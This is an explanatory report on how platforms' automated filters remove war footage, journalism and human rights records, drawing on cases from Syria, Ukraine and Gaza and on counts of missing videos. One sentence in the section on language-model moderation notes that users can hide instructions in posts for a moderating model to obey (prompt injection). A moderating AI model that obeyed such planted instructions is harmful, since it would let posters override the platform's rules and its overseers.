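# Automated content filters and the loss of atrocity footage, journalism and historical records

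## How platforms filter images and video

Social media platforms use automated filters to find violent, extremist and sexual material and take it out of public view, often before anyone has watched it. The same filters also catch images, video and text that people make or share to record what happened. Imad owned a pharmacy in Aleppo, Syria, until a government barrel bomb (a crude, unguided bomb) landed nearby in 2013, and local television crews filmed the dead in the market outside. Years later, he applied for asylum in the EU and had to prove that he had been there. He looked for the footage, which had once been on YouTube and Facebook, but it was gone.

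The BBC's *AI: War crimes evidence erased by social media platforms* (2023) includes his account but does not establish whether a filter or a human moderator removed the footage. Syrian journalists told the BBC that bombing raids had destroyed their recordings of the original footage. But Mnemonic, a human rights organisation in Berlin that copies war footage before platforms remove it, had saved three videos of the attack.

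From here on, "removal" means taking a post out of public view, though the platform may still hold a copy. "Deletion" means erasing the platform's stored copy, leaving only copies held elsewhere. Someone in Imad's position cannot tell which has happened.

### Why platforms filter

Much of the case for filtering rests on volume. *How technology detects violations* (2023), from Facebook and Instagram's owner Meta, contrasts billions of posts a day with thousands of reviewers. Volume matters most when people repeatedly copy the same material. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which he killed 51 people. Users can repost a video like that hundreds of thousands of times, spreading the killer's message further, and moderators who wait for reports of each copy will always be behind. Platforms had faced a similar problem since 2014, when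 propaganda from the Islamic State (ISIS) and other armed groups began to flood them.

The use of filters against images of child sexual abuse is hardly disputed, because practically no context makes such an image acceptable on a platform and each new viewing wrongs the child again. Adults whose intimate images circulate without their consent face a similar harm, since a picture removed from one site can resurface on another. For that reason, *Statement: Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, recommends automated matching against such images. People must still review whatever the filters do not handle. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that has criticised automated removal for years, considers relief for human moderators the main benefit of automated removal, because moderation pays little and can do devastating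 psychological damage. EFF adds that the people who label material to train the filters face much the same exposure.

Governments also set deadlines for removing material. Under the EU's regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, a platform must take material down within one hour of an authority's order, and risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it persistently fails to do so. Few critics of the filters want platforms to switch them off. Human Rights Watch criticised the draft of the EU rule in *Video Unavailable* (2020) because it would push platforms to remove too much, but accepts that companies are right to act promptly against material that could incite violence. The Oversight Board, the body of outside experts that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, accepts that detection at this scale needs automation.

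### Matching copies

BBC reporters ran a small test that let them observe several steps of the process from outside. Ihor Zakharenko, a former travel journalist, had filmed the bodies of at least 17 civilians in a suburb of Kyiv, and the reporters uploaded four of his videos to Instagram and YouTube from dummy accounts. Instagram removed three within a minute. YouTube age-restricted the same three, then removed them ten minutes later. When the reporters tried again, they could not upload the videos.

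Hash matching could explain why the second upload failed, though the BBC does not report the cause. A hash is a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from a file. The platform computes a hash for each new upload and compares it with the hashes of images and videos it has already judged. Some companies also pool hashes of terrorist material in a shared database. Comparing short strings is far quicker than comparing whole videos, so the check can run during the upload, and a match can block the post before it appears.

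The two families of hash function are cryptographic and perceptual. *Common Automation Models*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), explains that a cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact duplicates. A perceptual hash gives similar files similar fingerprints. In a common design, the fingerprint is a row of ones and zeros, and the system counts the positions where two rows differ. A picture and a slightly cropped copy might differ in 4 of 64 positions, while two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32. The platform chooses a limit, say 8, and treats any pair with that many differences or fewer as a match. A higher limit finds more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

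The system compares how pictures look. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) notes that very similar images of different things can match, while very different images of the same thing will not. Two people who film the same air strike from opposite ends of a street will produce videos with unrelated hashes. If a human rights group posts a clip to expose a killing and an armed group posts the same clip to boast of it, both copies will have the same hash.

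Hash matching also repeats any mistakes in its database. Human reviewers decide what goes into Meta's databases, which the company calls Media Matching Service banks. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that one reviewer wrongly added to a bank. The system then removed the cartoon wherever people posted it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

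### Scoring resemblance

Most war footage is new, so no database holds a hash of it. For new material, platforms use classifiers, which are models that score how likely a post is to break a given rule. To build one, a company collects posts, has reviewers label each as violating or not, and adjusts the model until its output is close to those labels. The model picks up whatever features go with the labels, such as blood, a weapon, bare skin or a banned flag. Because it detects resemblance to past violations, it can wrongly flag harmless posts that look similar. TSPA mentions a case in which Facebook's system mistook pictures of onions for nude body parts.

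Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate system that uses the model's score to decide whether to delete a post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. The platform acts on a post automatically when its score reaches a set value, called the confidence threshold. A platform can set several thresholds, for instance one for automatic removal and a lower one for human review.

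At any threshold, a classifier can remove a post that the platform's rules allow (a wrongful removal, or false positive) or leave up a post that breaks them (a missed violation, or false negative). For a given classifier, moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common.

In a hypothetical example, users upload 100,000 videos, and 1,000 of them break the rule on graphic violence. With a high threshold for removal, the platform might remove 700 of those and 300 permitted videos, so 70% of its removals are correct. With a lower threshold, it might remove 950 of the violating videos and 5,000 permitted ones. It then misses 50 violations instead of 300, but more than 80% of its removals are wrong. Permitted videos so outnumber violating ones that an error rate of about 5% among them produces more wrong removals than there are violations. Meta faced this trade-off after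 the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza, when it temporarily lowered its thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza in four policy areas, including violent and graphic content. According to the Oversight Board, the change made Meta less likely to miss violations but caused a drastic removal of posts that broke no rule.

Both errors are measured against the platform's own rules. If those rules forbid a video that would have helped a prosecutor, removing it does not count as an error, even though it takes evidence out of view.

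### Judging against a written rule

Changing what a classifier looks for usually means collecting new labels and training it again. A platform can instead use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It gives the model a post and a rule written in ordinary language, and asks whether the post breaks the rule. This method appeals to platforms because they can change their moderation by editing a sentence. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) calls it "policy-as-prompt" (a prompt is the text that a user or company gives the model). Meta planned in 2026 to move most of its review of some kinds of content to large language models, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

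*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one version of the procedure. The model receives an instruction, the policy and the content, and returns a label (violation or no violation), the probability of a violation, and a written explanation. The sample input also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. These details, which a hash lacks, could in principle help distinguish a news agency from an armed group. The platform must still decide how high a probability justifies removal.

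*Case as Judge* (2026) points out that small changes in how a company words or formats the rule can change the decision on the same post. Users can also hide instructions in a post, hoping the model will obey them. This is called prompt injection.

Platforms can combine these methods. One might check an upload for copies of known material, score it with several classifiers, and send uncertain cases to a language model or a person.

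### Human review and what happens to the post

Human reviewers see only some of the posts that filters flag. According to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024), the company's system sends a post to a reviewer when its assessment is uncertain or needs more input, and the reviewer can pass a hard case to specialists. When deciding what to do with a post, the system also considers how severe the violation would be and how fast the post is spreading.

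YouTube used to have people check material its software flagged as terrorist or violent extremist before removing it. In March 2020, with offices closing because of Covid-19, it announced that automated systems would temporarily start removing some content without human review. According to YouTube figures cited by Human Rights Watch, the platform removed 6.1 million videos for all reasons in the first three months of that year. Automated systems had flagged 93.4% of them, and about half of those flagged videos came down before any user had watched them. EFF warned at the time that such emergency measures tend to outlast the emergency, and in 2026 it described automated moderation as a permanent feature of the platforms.

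Removal is the best-known outcome, but a platform can also leave a post up behind a warning screen that viewers must click through, often with an age limit of 18. It can rank the post lower or leave it out of recommendations, so that few people see it. Platforms often combine these measures. When the Oversight Board took up a video of hostages whom Hamas had seized in the October 2023 attack, Meta restored the video with a warning screen, barred viewers under 18 and kept it out of recommendations. The Board questioned the limit on recommendations because such posts call attention to human rights abuses.

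Platforms count each account's violations, and enough of them lead to limits on posting and then to closure. Closure is the heaviest penalty because it removes every post from view, including those that broke no rule. Software can record many violations within hours, before the owner has contested the first mistake. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was closing Facebook and Instagram accounts in error and that AI often handled the owners' appeals too.

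### Notice, appeal and deletion

Platforms normally notify users after acting on their content. In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the main law on how platforms moderate, requires them to give a clear and specific statement of reasons. In a complaint against YouTube, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German civil liberties organisation, argues that users often cannot tell from the notices what they did wrong, which leaves them little basis for an appeal.

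Article 20 of the same law bars platforms from deciding appeals solely by automated means. In an Oversight Board case from late 2023, about a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, a classifier score determined both the removal of the video and the rejection of the user's appeal, with no human review at either stage.

Few users appeal. Between January and March 2020 Facebook acted on 25.5 million pieces of graphic violence. Users appealed in 479,700 cases, fewer than 2%, and the company restored 119,500 posts, about a quarter of those contested. That rate is a poor guide to the other 98%, since people who are sure they broke no rule are presumably more likely to appeal, while many others never see the notice or do not bother. Meta has since let users explain themselves when they appeal. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech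 rules. Eight in ten of those users gave an explanation, and one in five of those who did said they had posted to raise awareness.

Outsiders do not know how long companies keep removed posts that are never appealed or that lose their appeals. Facebook told Human Rights Watch in 2020 that the period varies with the type of abuse and that law enforcement can ask for an extension. It said it preserved removed posts for 90 days after a valid request, pending formal legal papers, but Human Rights Watch knew of posts that Facebook had kept much longer. YouTube once restored a video two years after taking it down. The BBC asked the platforms about storage for its report *Are tech companies removing evidence of war crimes?*, but TikTok answered none of the questions and instead sent its policies on protecting users during the war in Ukraine.

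## Removal, deletion and loss: what has disappeared

In January 2014 a barrel bomb destroyed a bakery in al-Bab, a town in Syria's Aleppo province. Abdulsalam, a local media activist, photographed the dead and wounded until he saw his cousin among them and went to help. He posted the pictures on Facebook within hours, partly to preserve them, since he did not know how long his camera or computer would survive. Seven months later Facebook told him by automated email that it had removed them because other users had complained they were too gory. By then the Islamic State had stormed the town, and his hard drive had burned along with his office.

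The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* recounts the case and quotes Ole Solvang, a Human Rights Watch researcher who was investigating a series of barrel-bomb attacks on bakeries in the area but never saw the photographs.

Imad's footage from Aleppo was also removed, but Mnemonic had already copied it. Abdulsalam's pictures are lost because no usable copy remains. Facebook may still have the files on a server, but neither Abdulsalam nor an investigator can use a copy that nobody outside the company can find or open. Removal alone can therefore amount to loss when the platform held the only copy, but even deletion does little harm if someone has kept a good copy elsewhere.

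A post can also stay online but reach almost nobody. A Ukrainian minister, Oleksandr Tkachenko, complained that war videos from Ukrainian media lost views once YouTube marked them as suitable only for adults, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Users say a platform is shadow-banning an account when it limits the account's reach without telling the owner. These limits can continue after the platform restores an account. A Palestinian news group told Middle East Eye that its audience dwindled after Meta reinstated it. The group could see its numbers fall but not why, and a drop in interest would look much the same from outside.

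The video that YouTube restored after two years could still help a historian or a prosecutor, but by then it was no longer news.

### The YouTube removals of 2017

In the summer of 2017, YouTube began using machine learning to find violent and extremist videos on its site, and Syrian channels started to disappear. Hadi al-Khatib, a co-founder of Syrian Archive, the group from which Mnemonic grew, told The New Arab that he had reviewed around 900 groups and individuals and that YouTube had closed some 180 channels. The Intercept's report that the system shut down 900 groups and individuals almost overnight is probably a misreading of these figures.

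The closures affected people whose work was to record the war. Bellingcat, a British-based organisation that analyses images from conflict zones, lost a channel, and YouTube took down material from Airwars, which tracks the toll of air strikes. The Idlib Media Center, one of the few groups filming in the last province that rebels controlled, lost three years of work. Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues wrote in a 2019 publication for EFF, Syrian Archive and the video rights group WITNESS that YouTube's automated flagging had ended thousands of Syrian channels, including those of the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights and the Aleppo Media Center.

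Closing a channel does far more damage than removing a video. In the first months, Syrian Archive negotiated the return of about 20 channels, which restored some 400,000 videos, an average of 20,000 per channel. Another 150,000 videos were still waiting for a decision, and al-Khatib said at the time that nothing had yet been lost forever.

Restoration was slow and did not always last. Al-Khatib's team would check that an account was doing genuine documentation and send it to YouTube, but the material would come down again a few days later. Restoration also depended on knowing whom to ask. The Idlib Media Center recovered some of its videos only after it turned to Syrian Archive. Talal Kharrat, a manager at the Qasioun News Agency, which had 80 correspondents across Syria, told The Intercept that YouTube had removed nearly 6,000 of the agency's videos since 2014. He had written to YouTube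 through its help button and received no reply. A YouTube spokesperson conceded that the company had handled the launch badly and should have kept human rights groups better informed.

Al-Mutez Billah, a Syrian citizen journalist, used his YouTube page to collect videos of air strikes and jihadist takeovers. The Islamic State executed him for this work when he was 21. Three years later, in 2017, YouTube's software took down the page, and nobody could get it restored because its owner was dead. AFP's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021) quotes his friend Sarmad Jilane, who described the loss as "an entire archive of our life". It is unclear whether anyone had copied the videos first, so they may be lost or only inaccessible.

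Al Jaloud and colleagues write that wrongly removed material is almost impossible to restore when the person who posted it has died, is in prison or has no access to email, all of which are common in war. In October 2025, Meta closed the Instagram account of Saleh Aljafarawi, a Gaza journalist, within days of his killing. TRT World's *Meta just erased slain Gaza journalist Aljafarawi from IG* (2025) links the closure to Israeli pressure on the company, but the cause is not established.

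### Counting what is gone

Platforms do not publish a list of the documentation they remove, so the best measurements come from people who kept their own copies. Syrian Archive finds accounts that post human rights material and saves the posts on its servers. Every month, a script checks whether each post is still at its original address and records the result.

By May 2019 this method had found at least 206,077 videos posted since 2011 that were no longer available on YouTube. Al Jaloud and colleagues report that 381 of them documented air strikes on hospitals and other medical facilities. One, from August 2012, showed government forces shelling the national hospital in Tafas with staff and patients inside. The researchers also found missing videos from other wars, including one of the 2016 bombing of a large hall in Sana'a, Yemen, and one of Russian military equipment in the Donbas.

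A year later the total had passed 350,000, according to a Thomson Reuters Foundation report in the Taipei Times (2020). Jeff Deutch, a researcher at Syrian Archive, said that the missing share of its Syrian material on YouTube had risen from 13% to 20% since the start of 2020. He called this roughly a doubling, though it is a rise of about half. The Economist (2020) reported that the collection had nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos up to June 2020, and that 21% of them had disappeared. If the collection was about that size all year, some 120,000 videos disappeared in five months, compared with a little over 200,000 in the eight years to May 2019.

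That period includes the start of YouTube's switch, during the pandemic, to removing videos without human review. The company acknowledged in a transparency report, quoted by AFP, that it was "removing more content that may not be violative of our policies". The timing is the strongest sign in any of these counts that filters caused a large part of the disappearances, although it does not show how large. By March 2021 almost a quarter of the collection was missing from YouTube.

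These snapshots miss videos that came down and went back up between checks. AFP reported that Syrian Archive had by then helped restore more than 650,000 videos removed since 2017. That is well above the roughly 350,000 missing in mid-2020, so YouTube must have taken down many more Syrian videos than were missing at any single check.

Human Rights Watch checked the Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts it had cited as evidence of abuses in its reports since 2007. Of 5,396 items in 4,739 reports, 619 (11%) were no longer available. In May 2020 it sent the companies the dead links and asked for access to the material again so that it could archive it. Google had not replied by September, when Human Rights Watch published *Social Media Platforms Remove War Crimes Evidence* (2020).

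The share is about half of Syrian Archive's, but the two collections are hard to compare. Human Rights Watch's items came from many countries and three platforms, and most of the reports were less than five years old. Each post had also stayed up long enough for a researcher to find, check and cite it. Neither collection is a random sample of war footage, so neither percentage applies to conflicts in general.

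The most recent figures are for what Mnemonic has saved. In 2023 the BBC reported that Mnemonic had copied more than 700,000 images from Syria, Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine before platforms removed them. New Lines Magazine's *Preserving the Ephemera of War* reports a collection of more than 15 million records, with over 25,000 a day arriving from Gaza alone, and LawPod's *Nataliia Gladkova On The Ukrainian Archive* gives over 7.6 million for the Ukrainian part, most of them from Telegram. Those larger totals include every record that Mnemonic keeps, whether or not the original is still online, though they are sometimes mistaken for counts of removed material.

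Syrian Archive could not run its monthly check on Facebook because the company restricts outside researchers' access to its data, so outsiders know about removals there from complaints. Yahya Daoud, a Syrian rescue worker, posted a photograph in May 2020 of a woman who died in the 2012 Houla massacre. By the end of that month, Facebook had closed his account, which he had used as a diary of the war since 2011. He told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that he had relied on it as his archive.

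The Palestinian digital rights group Sada Social found that 31% of the violations it documented in 2024 took place on Instagram, 27% on TikTok and 24% on Facebook, and that 29% of the total affected journalists, according to Global Voices' *Digital erasure* (2025). *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* (Kishtwari, 2026) describes a larger study by the Palestinian organisation 7amleh and Fabio Cristiano of Utrecht University. They analysed 3,520 cases that users had reported to 7amleh, including removed posts, restricted accounts and reduced visibility.

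Reports like these show what kinds of incidents occur, and there are too many to be a handful of accidents. They cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many posts were left untouched or how many affected users never complained. A group that is well known among Palestinian users will also receive more reports from them than from anyone else.

### How much of it did filters remove?

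Nobody has established what share of the missing posts was removed by automated filters. A script that checks links can detect that a post is gone, but not who took it down. Only the social media companies have the logs that would connect each missing video with a decision, and Al Jaloud and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that no major company published its error rate.

Many posts disappear because their owners remove them. People who filmed a protest may later hide the video to protect themselves or the people in it. Christoph Koettl of Amnesty International received a link to a video that, according to his source, showed an unlawful killing in Nigeria, but the video was gone when he clicked. YouTube told him that it could not restore the video, and a spokesperson later explained that in such cases the company must respect the wishes of the person who posted it. The Center for Urban History's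 *Telegram Archive of the War* (2024) describes how Telegram administrators in wartime Ukraine delete whole channels and chats, and how users rewrite or erase their comments.

Platform enforcement can also lead owners to withdraw footage that no filter has removed. The Violations Documentation Center, which had recorded abuses in Syria since 2011, closed its YouTube channel to the public in 2014 after YouTube warned it about graphic videos.

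Online material also disappears through ordinary decay. BuzzFeed's *Silicon Valley Can't Be Trusted With Our History* describes how much of the online record of Egypt's 2011 uprising fell apart as picture-hosting sites went out of business and link-shortening services shut down. In Current Affairs' *Who Will Save the Internet From Disappearing?*, an interviewee cites Pew research finding that 38% of web addresses about ten years old no longer worked. That figure covers web pages of all kinds, so it is not a baseline for YouTube videos, which do not depend on small sites staying in business. It does mean that a disappearance rate of 11% over several years is not, by itself, evidence of filtering.

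By 2020, almost 12% of the roughly one million tweets that Syrian Archive had logged were gone, compared with 21% of its YouTube videos. That year Twitter told Human Rights Watch that it did not block posts at upload by analysing their content and that people took part in decisions based on content, though it could close some accounts automatically for their behaviour. Twitter's 12% is not a reliable baseline for normal loss, and the nine-point gap does not show how much YouTube's filters removed, because tweets are mostly text, graphic video breaks more rules, and the 12% includes tweets lost when Twitter closed accounts.

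The counts also leave out the material that filters catch fastest. Syrian Archive can check only posts it has already copied, and Human Rights Watch only posts it has cited. A video that YouTube blocks during upload never has a public address. YouTube said that, of the videos its software flagged in the second quarter of 2019, it took down 80% before anyone had seen them. Some of the people who filmed those videos still have the files, but others may have deleted them to free space on their phones, believing they were safe online. Alexa Koenig, who directed the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that nobody knew how many people were trying and failing to make themselves heard.

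The counts therefore include some posts that disappeared for reasons unrelated to filters and omit an unknown number that filters removed.

### What the BBC's test adds

Someone who uploads a video as a test knows when it went up and that its owner did not delete it. The BBC ran such a test with Ihor Zakharenko's four films from the Kyiv suburb, described in the previous section. The reporters used dummy accounts and the removals came within minutes, so mass complaints from viewers are an unlikely explanation. An automated filter is by far the most likely cause, although neither company confirmed it.

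Zakharenko had filmed the bodies partly to answer Russian claims that such scenes were fake and that Russian troops had not touched civilians. Facebook and Instagram had quickly removed his own uploads too, which suggests that the BBC's videos were not removed only because its accounts were new. The reporters appealed, arguing that the videos contained evidence of war crimes, but the appeal failed. Meta and YouTube say their rules let graphic war footage stay up for adults when it is in the public interest.

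Four videos by one man about one massacre are not enough to estimate an error rate. The reporters also did not post comparable footage from other wars, or the same videos from an established news outlet's account. Either test might have shown what triggered the filters. Because the files still existed, the videos were removed but not lost. YouTube told the BBC that it is not an archive and that people who document abuses should follow good practice in securing their own copies. That is sound advice for a professional like Zakharenko, but Abdulsalam had tried to follow it and his other copies burned.

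Companies occasionally confirm the cause of a removal themselves. Baraa Razzouk, a student journalist in Idlib, lost more than a dozen videos in June 2020 and received only automated emails. After a reporter asked about his account, YouTube said it had removed the videos in error and restored 17 of them, although nobody had appealed.

### Removals that no filter caused

Between 3 and 7 October 2025, YouTube closed the channels of three Palestinian human rights groups: Al-Haq, the Al Mezan Center for Human Rights and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights. The closures removed more than 700 videos, including a film about mothers in Gaza and an investigation into the killing of a Palestinian American journalist. The US government had imposed sanctions on the groups in September because of their work with the International Criminal Court on cases against Israeli officials. *YouTube Quietly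 Erased More Than 700 Videos Documenting Israeli Human Rights Violations* (Mazurov and Valdez, 2025) reports that YouTube confirmed it had closed the accounts because of the sanctions. The legal basis for the closures is disputed, and the article quotes the objection that the law behind the sanctions exempts information, including documents and videos.

Mazurov and Valdez report that Al Mezan received no warning. Al-Haq received a message that its "content violates our guidelines". Anyone relying on that message would have counted the closure as moderation, and perhaps as another filter mistake, so the notices that platforms attach to missing posts are an unreliable guide to why the posts disappeared. It is unknown whether YouTube has erased its stored copies or only closed the channels. The groups may well hold originals of the films they made themselves.

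Governments also ask platforms to remove individual posts. *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (Biddle, 2026) describes company records showing that Israel asked Meta to remove posts that mourned Iran's leader Ali Khamenei or supported Iranian attacks, as well as images of Iranian missile strikes. In some requests, Israel claimed only that a post broke Meta's own rules, not that it was illegal. Meta granted some of the requests, on unclear grounds, and did not say how many. Its spokesperson said that anyone can report a post and that the company judges every report by the same policies.

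In November 2023 Israeli officials said Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had acted on 92% of Israel's requests about Palestinian content, Global Voices reported. That figure would mean less if most of the posts clearly broke the platforms' rules. Other governments also ask for removals. YouTube removed videos about Russia's Wagner mercenary company after an appeal from Ukraine's culture ministry. Several countries and the EU police agency Europol run special units that flag posts to the platforms, and Human Rights Watch could not establish how much of the flagged material, if any, those units keep.

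Ordinary users can also get documentation taken down. In September 2017 Facebook removed images of atrocities against the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, after other users flagged them as disturbing. It later admitted some mistakes. Memorial of Heroes, a Ukrainian project that records the lives of people killed in the war, lost its YouTube channel six times within about a month in late 2025 and got it back. Its editor blamed coordinated reports against the channel, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Destroying our memory*. The International Council on Archives' *SAHR Newsletter* (2026) records that Bangladeshi community archivists lost their Meta pages through false copyright claims.

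Once a reviewer accepts a complaint or a government request about a video and adds the video to a hash database, filters can also remove copies that nobody complained about.

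## Why filters mistake documentation for violations

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attackers broadcast some of their violence on social media. According to Jewish Insider's *Meta grapples with regulating violent content in Israel-Hamas war* (2023), Meta later noticed that users were sharing the videos to condemn the attack and to answer people who denied it had happened. One user posted a video of an Israeli woman being taken hostage, with a caption urging people to watch it and understand the threats Israel faced. Meta removed the post under its ban on videos of terrorist attacks.

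The same video can be posted to boast about an attack or to condemn it, and a filter that receives only the file cannot tell which, however it is trained. More often, the propaganda and the documentation are different videos that look alike. An armed group might film its fighters launching rockets while a resident films the street where they land, and both videos would contain smoke, uniforms, rubble and blood. A classifier whose violating examples are mostly propaganda will give the resident's video a high violation score too.

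A classifier can learn its labels correctly and still block documentation, because the labels themselves treat it as a violation. *SafeLens* (2026), a research paper on filtering video, includes a policy that blocks content involving "war scenes, military actions, terrorism actions, heresy activities". For drug and weapon sales, the policy blocks content "promoting" them, but it makes no such distinction for war. A model that followed this policy perfectly would flag every news report from a front line. Large platforms have more permissive public rules, but a company that trains its filter on ready-made data also adopts the judgements behind the labels.

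Written testimony runs a similar risk. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested language models under several written rules. One rule, based only on appearance, classed text as unsafe if its violent or extremist expressions were "explicit, repeated, severe, or dominant", and safe if they were brief or incidental. Some models flagged inoffensive text because of positive or event-related wording. Even a model that applied the appearance rule correctly would have to flag a survivor's detailed account of a massacre.

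### A verdict that follows every copy

On 17 October 2023 an explosion at al-Ahli Hospital in Gaza City killed and wounded civilians. The health ministry in Hamas-run Gaza blamed an Israeli air strike, and the Israeli military blamed a misfired rocket from the armed group Islamic Jihad. One widely shared image appeared to show the burning hospital and a clothed man with a bloodied torso lying beside a pool of blood. Instagram and Facebook removed posts of the image, or prompted users to delete them, for breaking the rules on "nudity or sexual activity".

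The Intercept's *Instagram Censored Image of Gaza Hospital Bombing, Claims It's Too Sexual* (2023) describes screenshots of Instagram's removal notices. In one, Instagram cited a ban on showing genitals or buttocks, although the picture does not appear to show either. In another, Instagram told the user that the post "looks similar to other posts that were removed" under those rules. This wording suggests an automated comparison with earlier removals, though Meta did not confirm this. If so, one mistaken removal would have been enough to flag other copies. The Intercept could not verify that the picture came from al-Ahli hospital. Some users posted other graphic pictures of the hospital without having them removed, so a deliberate ban on the scene is unlikely.

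Hash matching applies a reviewer's decision to every copy of a file, whatever the new caption, because the caption is not part of the file. Removing a copy can therefore be wrong even if the reviewer was right about the first post. After 7 October Meta deliberately used matching this way. When its specialist teams decided that a video broke the rules on graphic violence, incitement or dangerous organisations, its matching banks automatically removed identical videos. The Oversight Board reports that Meta withheld the strikes (penalties that add up to account limits) that normally come with such removals, but users still lost their posts.

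Editing a video can prevent a hash filter from matching it. Human Rights Watch noted in 2020 that shortening a video, changing its speed or adding context could be enough. A newsroom that cuts footage into a report may therefore get it past the filter, while a witness who reposts the raw file does not. Propagandists can also edit their videos, and they have more reason to learn how.

### The shared database

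The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, lets member companies check uploads against a shared database of hashes. Members can add hashes of terrorist material they find. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, up from the roughly 300,000 unique hashes that Human Rights Watch reported for July 2020.

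The 2.4 million hashes represent about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and some 200 texts. One item can have several hashes because members use more than one kind of hash and because people keep posting altered versions. The database grew by about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but GIFCT (2025) had already counted about 408,000 distinct items a year earlier, so most of the growth probably came from new versions of known material.

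About 92% of the hashes are labelled by type of behaviour. Of these, 76% are for glorification of terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent threats. About 13% of all hashes are labelled with a particular attack. The 2022 killing of one person in Udaipur, India, which the attackers filmed, accounts for almost 120,000 hashes, more than the Christchurch mosque attack.

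GIFCT's criteria cover severe material that terrorists and violent extremists produce themselves, so they should exclude videos by bystanders and rescuers. But they include the killers' own films, which may be the best record of the crime. If a journalist posts such a film to expose the killers, its hash will still match a database entry labelled as glorification.

According to GIFCT, adding a hash does not cause other platforms to remove anything. Each member decides what to do with a match, and GIFCT's outline of the process has a person review the post before the platform acts. Human Rights Watch expected that small companies would remove matches automatically because they could not afford to review each one. *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), which summarizes a discussion held by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and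 rights groups, raises a similar concern about small platforms.

Members can record whether they agree with a hash, but only about 2% of hashes had such feedback at the end of 2025, the same as a year earlier. Nearly all of it was positive. That could mean the database is accurate, or that members rarely look closely enough to object.

Checking also becomes harder with time. Nobody can turn a hash back into the picture, and GIFCT does not store the source files. Once the company that supplied a hash has deleted the original, nobody can look at that file again to check the verdict. GIFCT allows members to withdraw a hash when the original is lost, but does not require them to.

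The companies that use GIFCT's database also oversee it. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube sit on GIFCT's Operating Board and fund its operations. The members elected Discord and Twitch to join them on the board for 2026. X, formerly Twitter, left GIFCT in 2025. GIFCT also has an Independent Advisory Committee, with members from governments, universities and civil society. In 2024 researchers from START, a consortium that studies terrorism, led a review of the database with member platforms and experts from six government and civil society organisations.

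People whose posts match a hash have had little part in this process. In 2020, sixteen civil society groups complained to GIFCT that the database offered no remedy for improper removals, and in 2025 the Global Network Initiative was still calling for a way to challenge them. One participant in the Initiative's discussion argued that refusing to use shared hashes would probably pose greater risks to human rights, particularly for children and for preventing violence. The argument is strong for images of child abuse, where context hardly matters, and for footage of a massacre that is spreading live. It is weaker for an old propaganda film that historians and prosecutors now have reason to share.

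### The Al-Shifa Hospital video

Matching cannot help with footage that no reviewer has judged, and in October 2023 Meta faced a surge of it. The company lowered its thresholds for posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. According to the Oversight Board's December 2023 decision *Al-Shifa Hospital*, Meta did so because it put safety first and wanted to miss fewer violations when it had too few people to review posts.

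In the second week of November, during Israel's ground offensive in northern Gaza, an Instagram user posted a video apparently filmed after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It shows people on the ground, including children, some lifeless and others injured and crying. One child, apparently dead, has a severe head injury. The caption, in Arabic and English, blamed the "usurping occupation", meaning the Israeli army, and tagged human rights and news organisations.

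Meta's systems removed the video under a rule against showing internal organs outside a medical setting. The user appealed, and the system rejected the appeal because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rule. No human reviewed either decision. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, writing that the post did not incite violence and that its removal was biased against the suffering of Palestinians.

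After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the video again and could not conclusively determine whether internal organs were visible. It called the video "borderline". It said the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen even if organs were visible, because the user had posted it to raise awareness. Meta restored it for adults behind a warning screen but kept it out of recommendations.

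The Board overturned the original removal on 19 December. It held that Meta should not remove borderline footage when the public interest is so high, and that keeping the restored video out of recommendations was disproportionate. Meta's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) acknowledges that disagreement but announces no further action, because Meta had already restored the post.

Meta's written rule was partly at fault. Its introduction allowed graphic material that condemns or raises awareness of abuses, but the specific clause banned all videos with visible organs and did not give reviewers the option of a warning screen. A human reviewer who saw organs and followed the clause would also have removed the video. The Board found that Meta's automated systems did not appear to be set up to apply a warning screen when the context condemned the violence. It was unclear whether they could send such a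 post to a human reviewer.

The lower threshold may not have caused this removal. The Board wrote only that the change may have made matters worse. Its decision does not give the video's classifier score, which might have exceeded the old threshold too. If it did, the main causes were what the classifier had learned and the absence of a human check.

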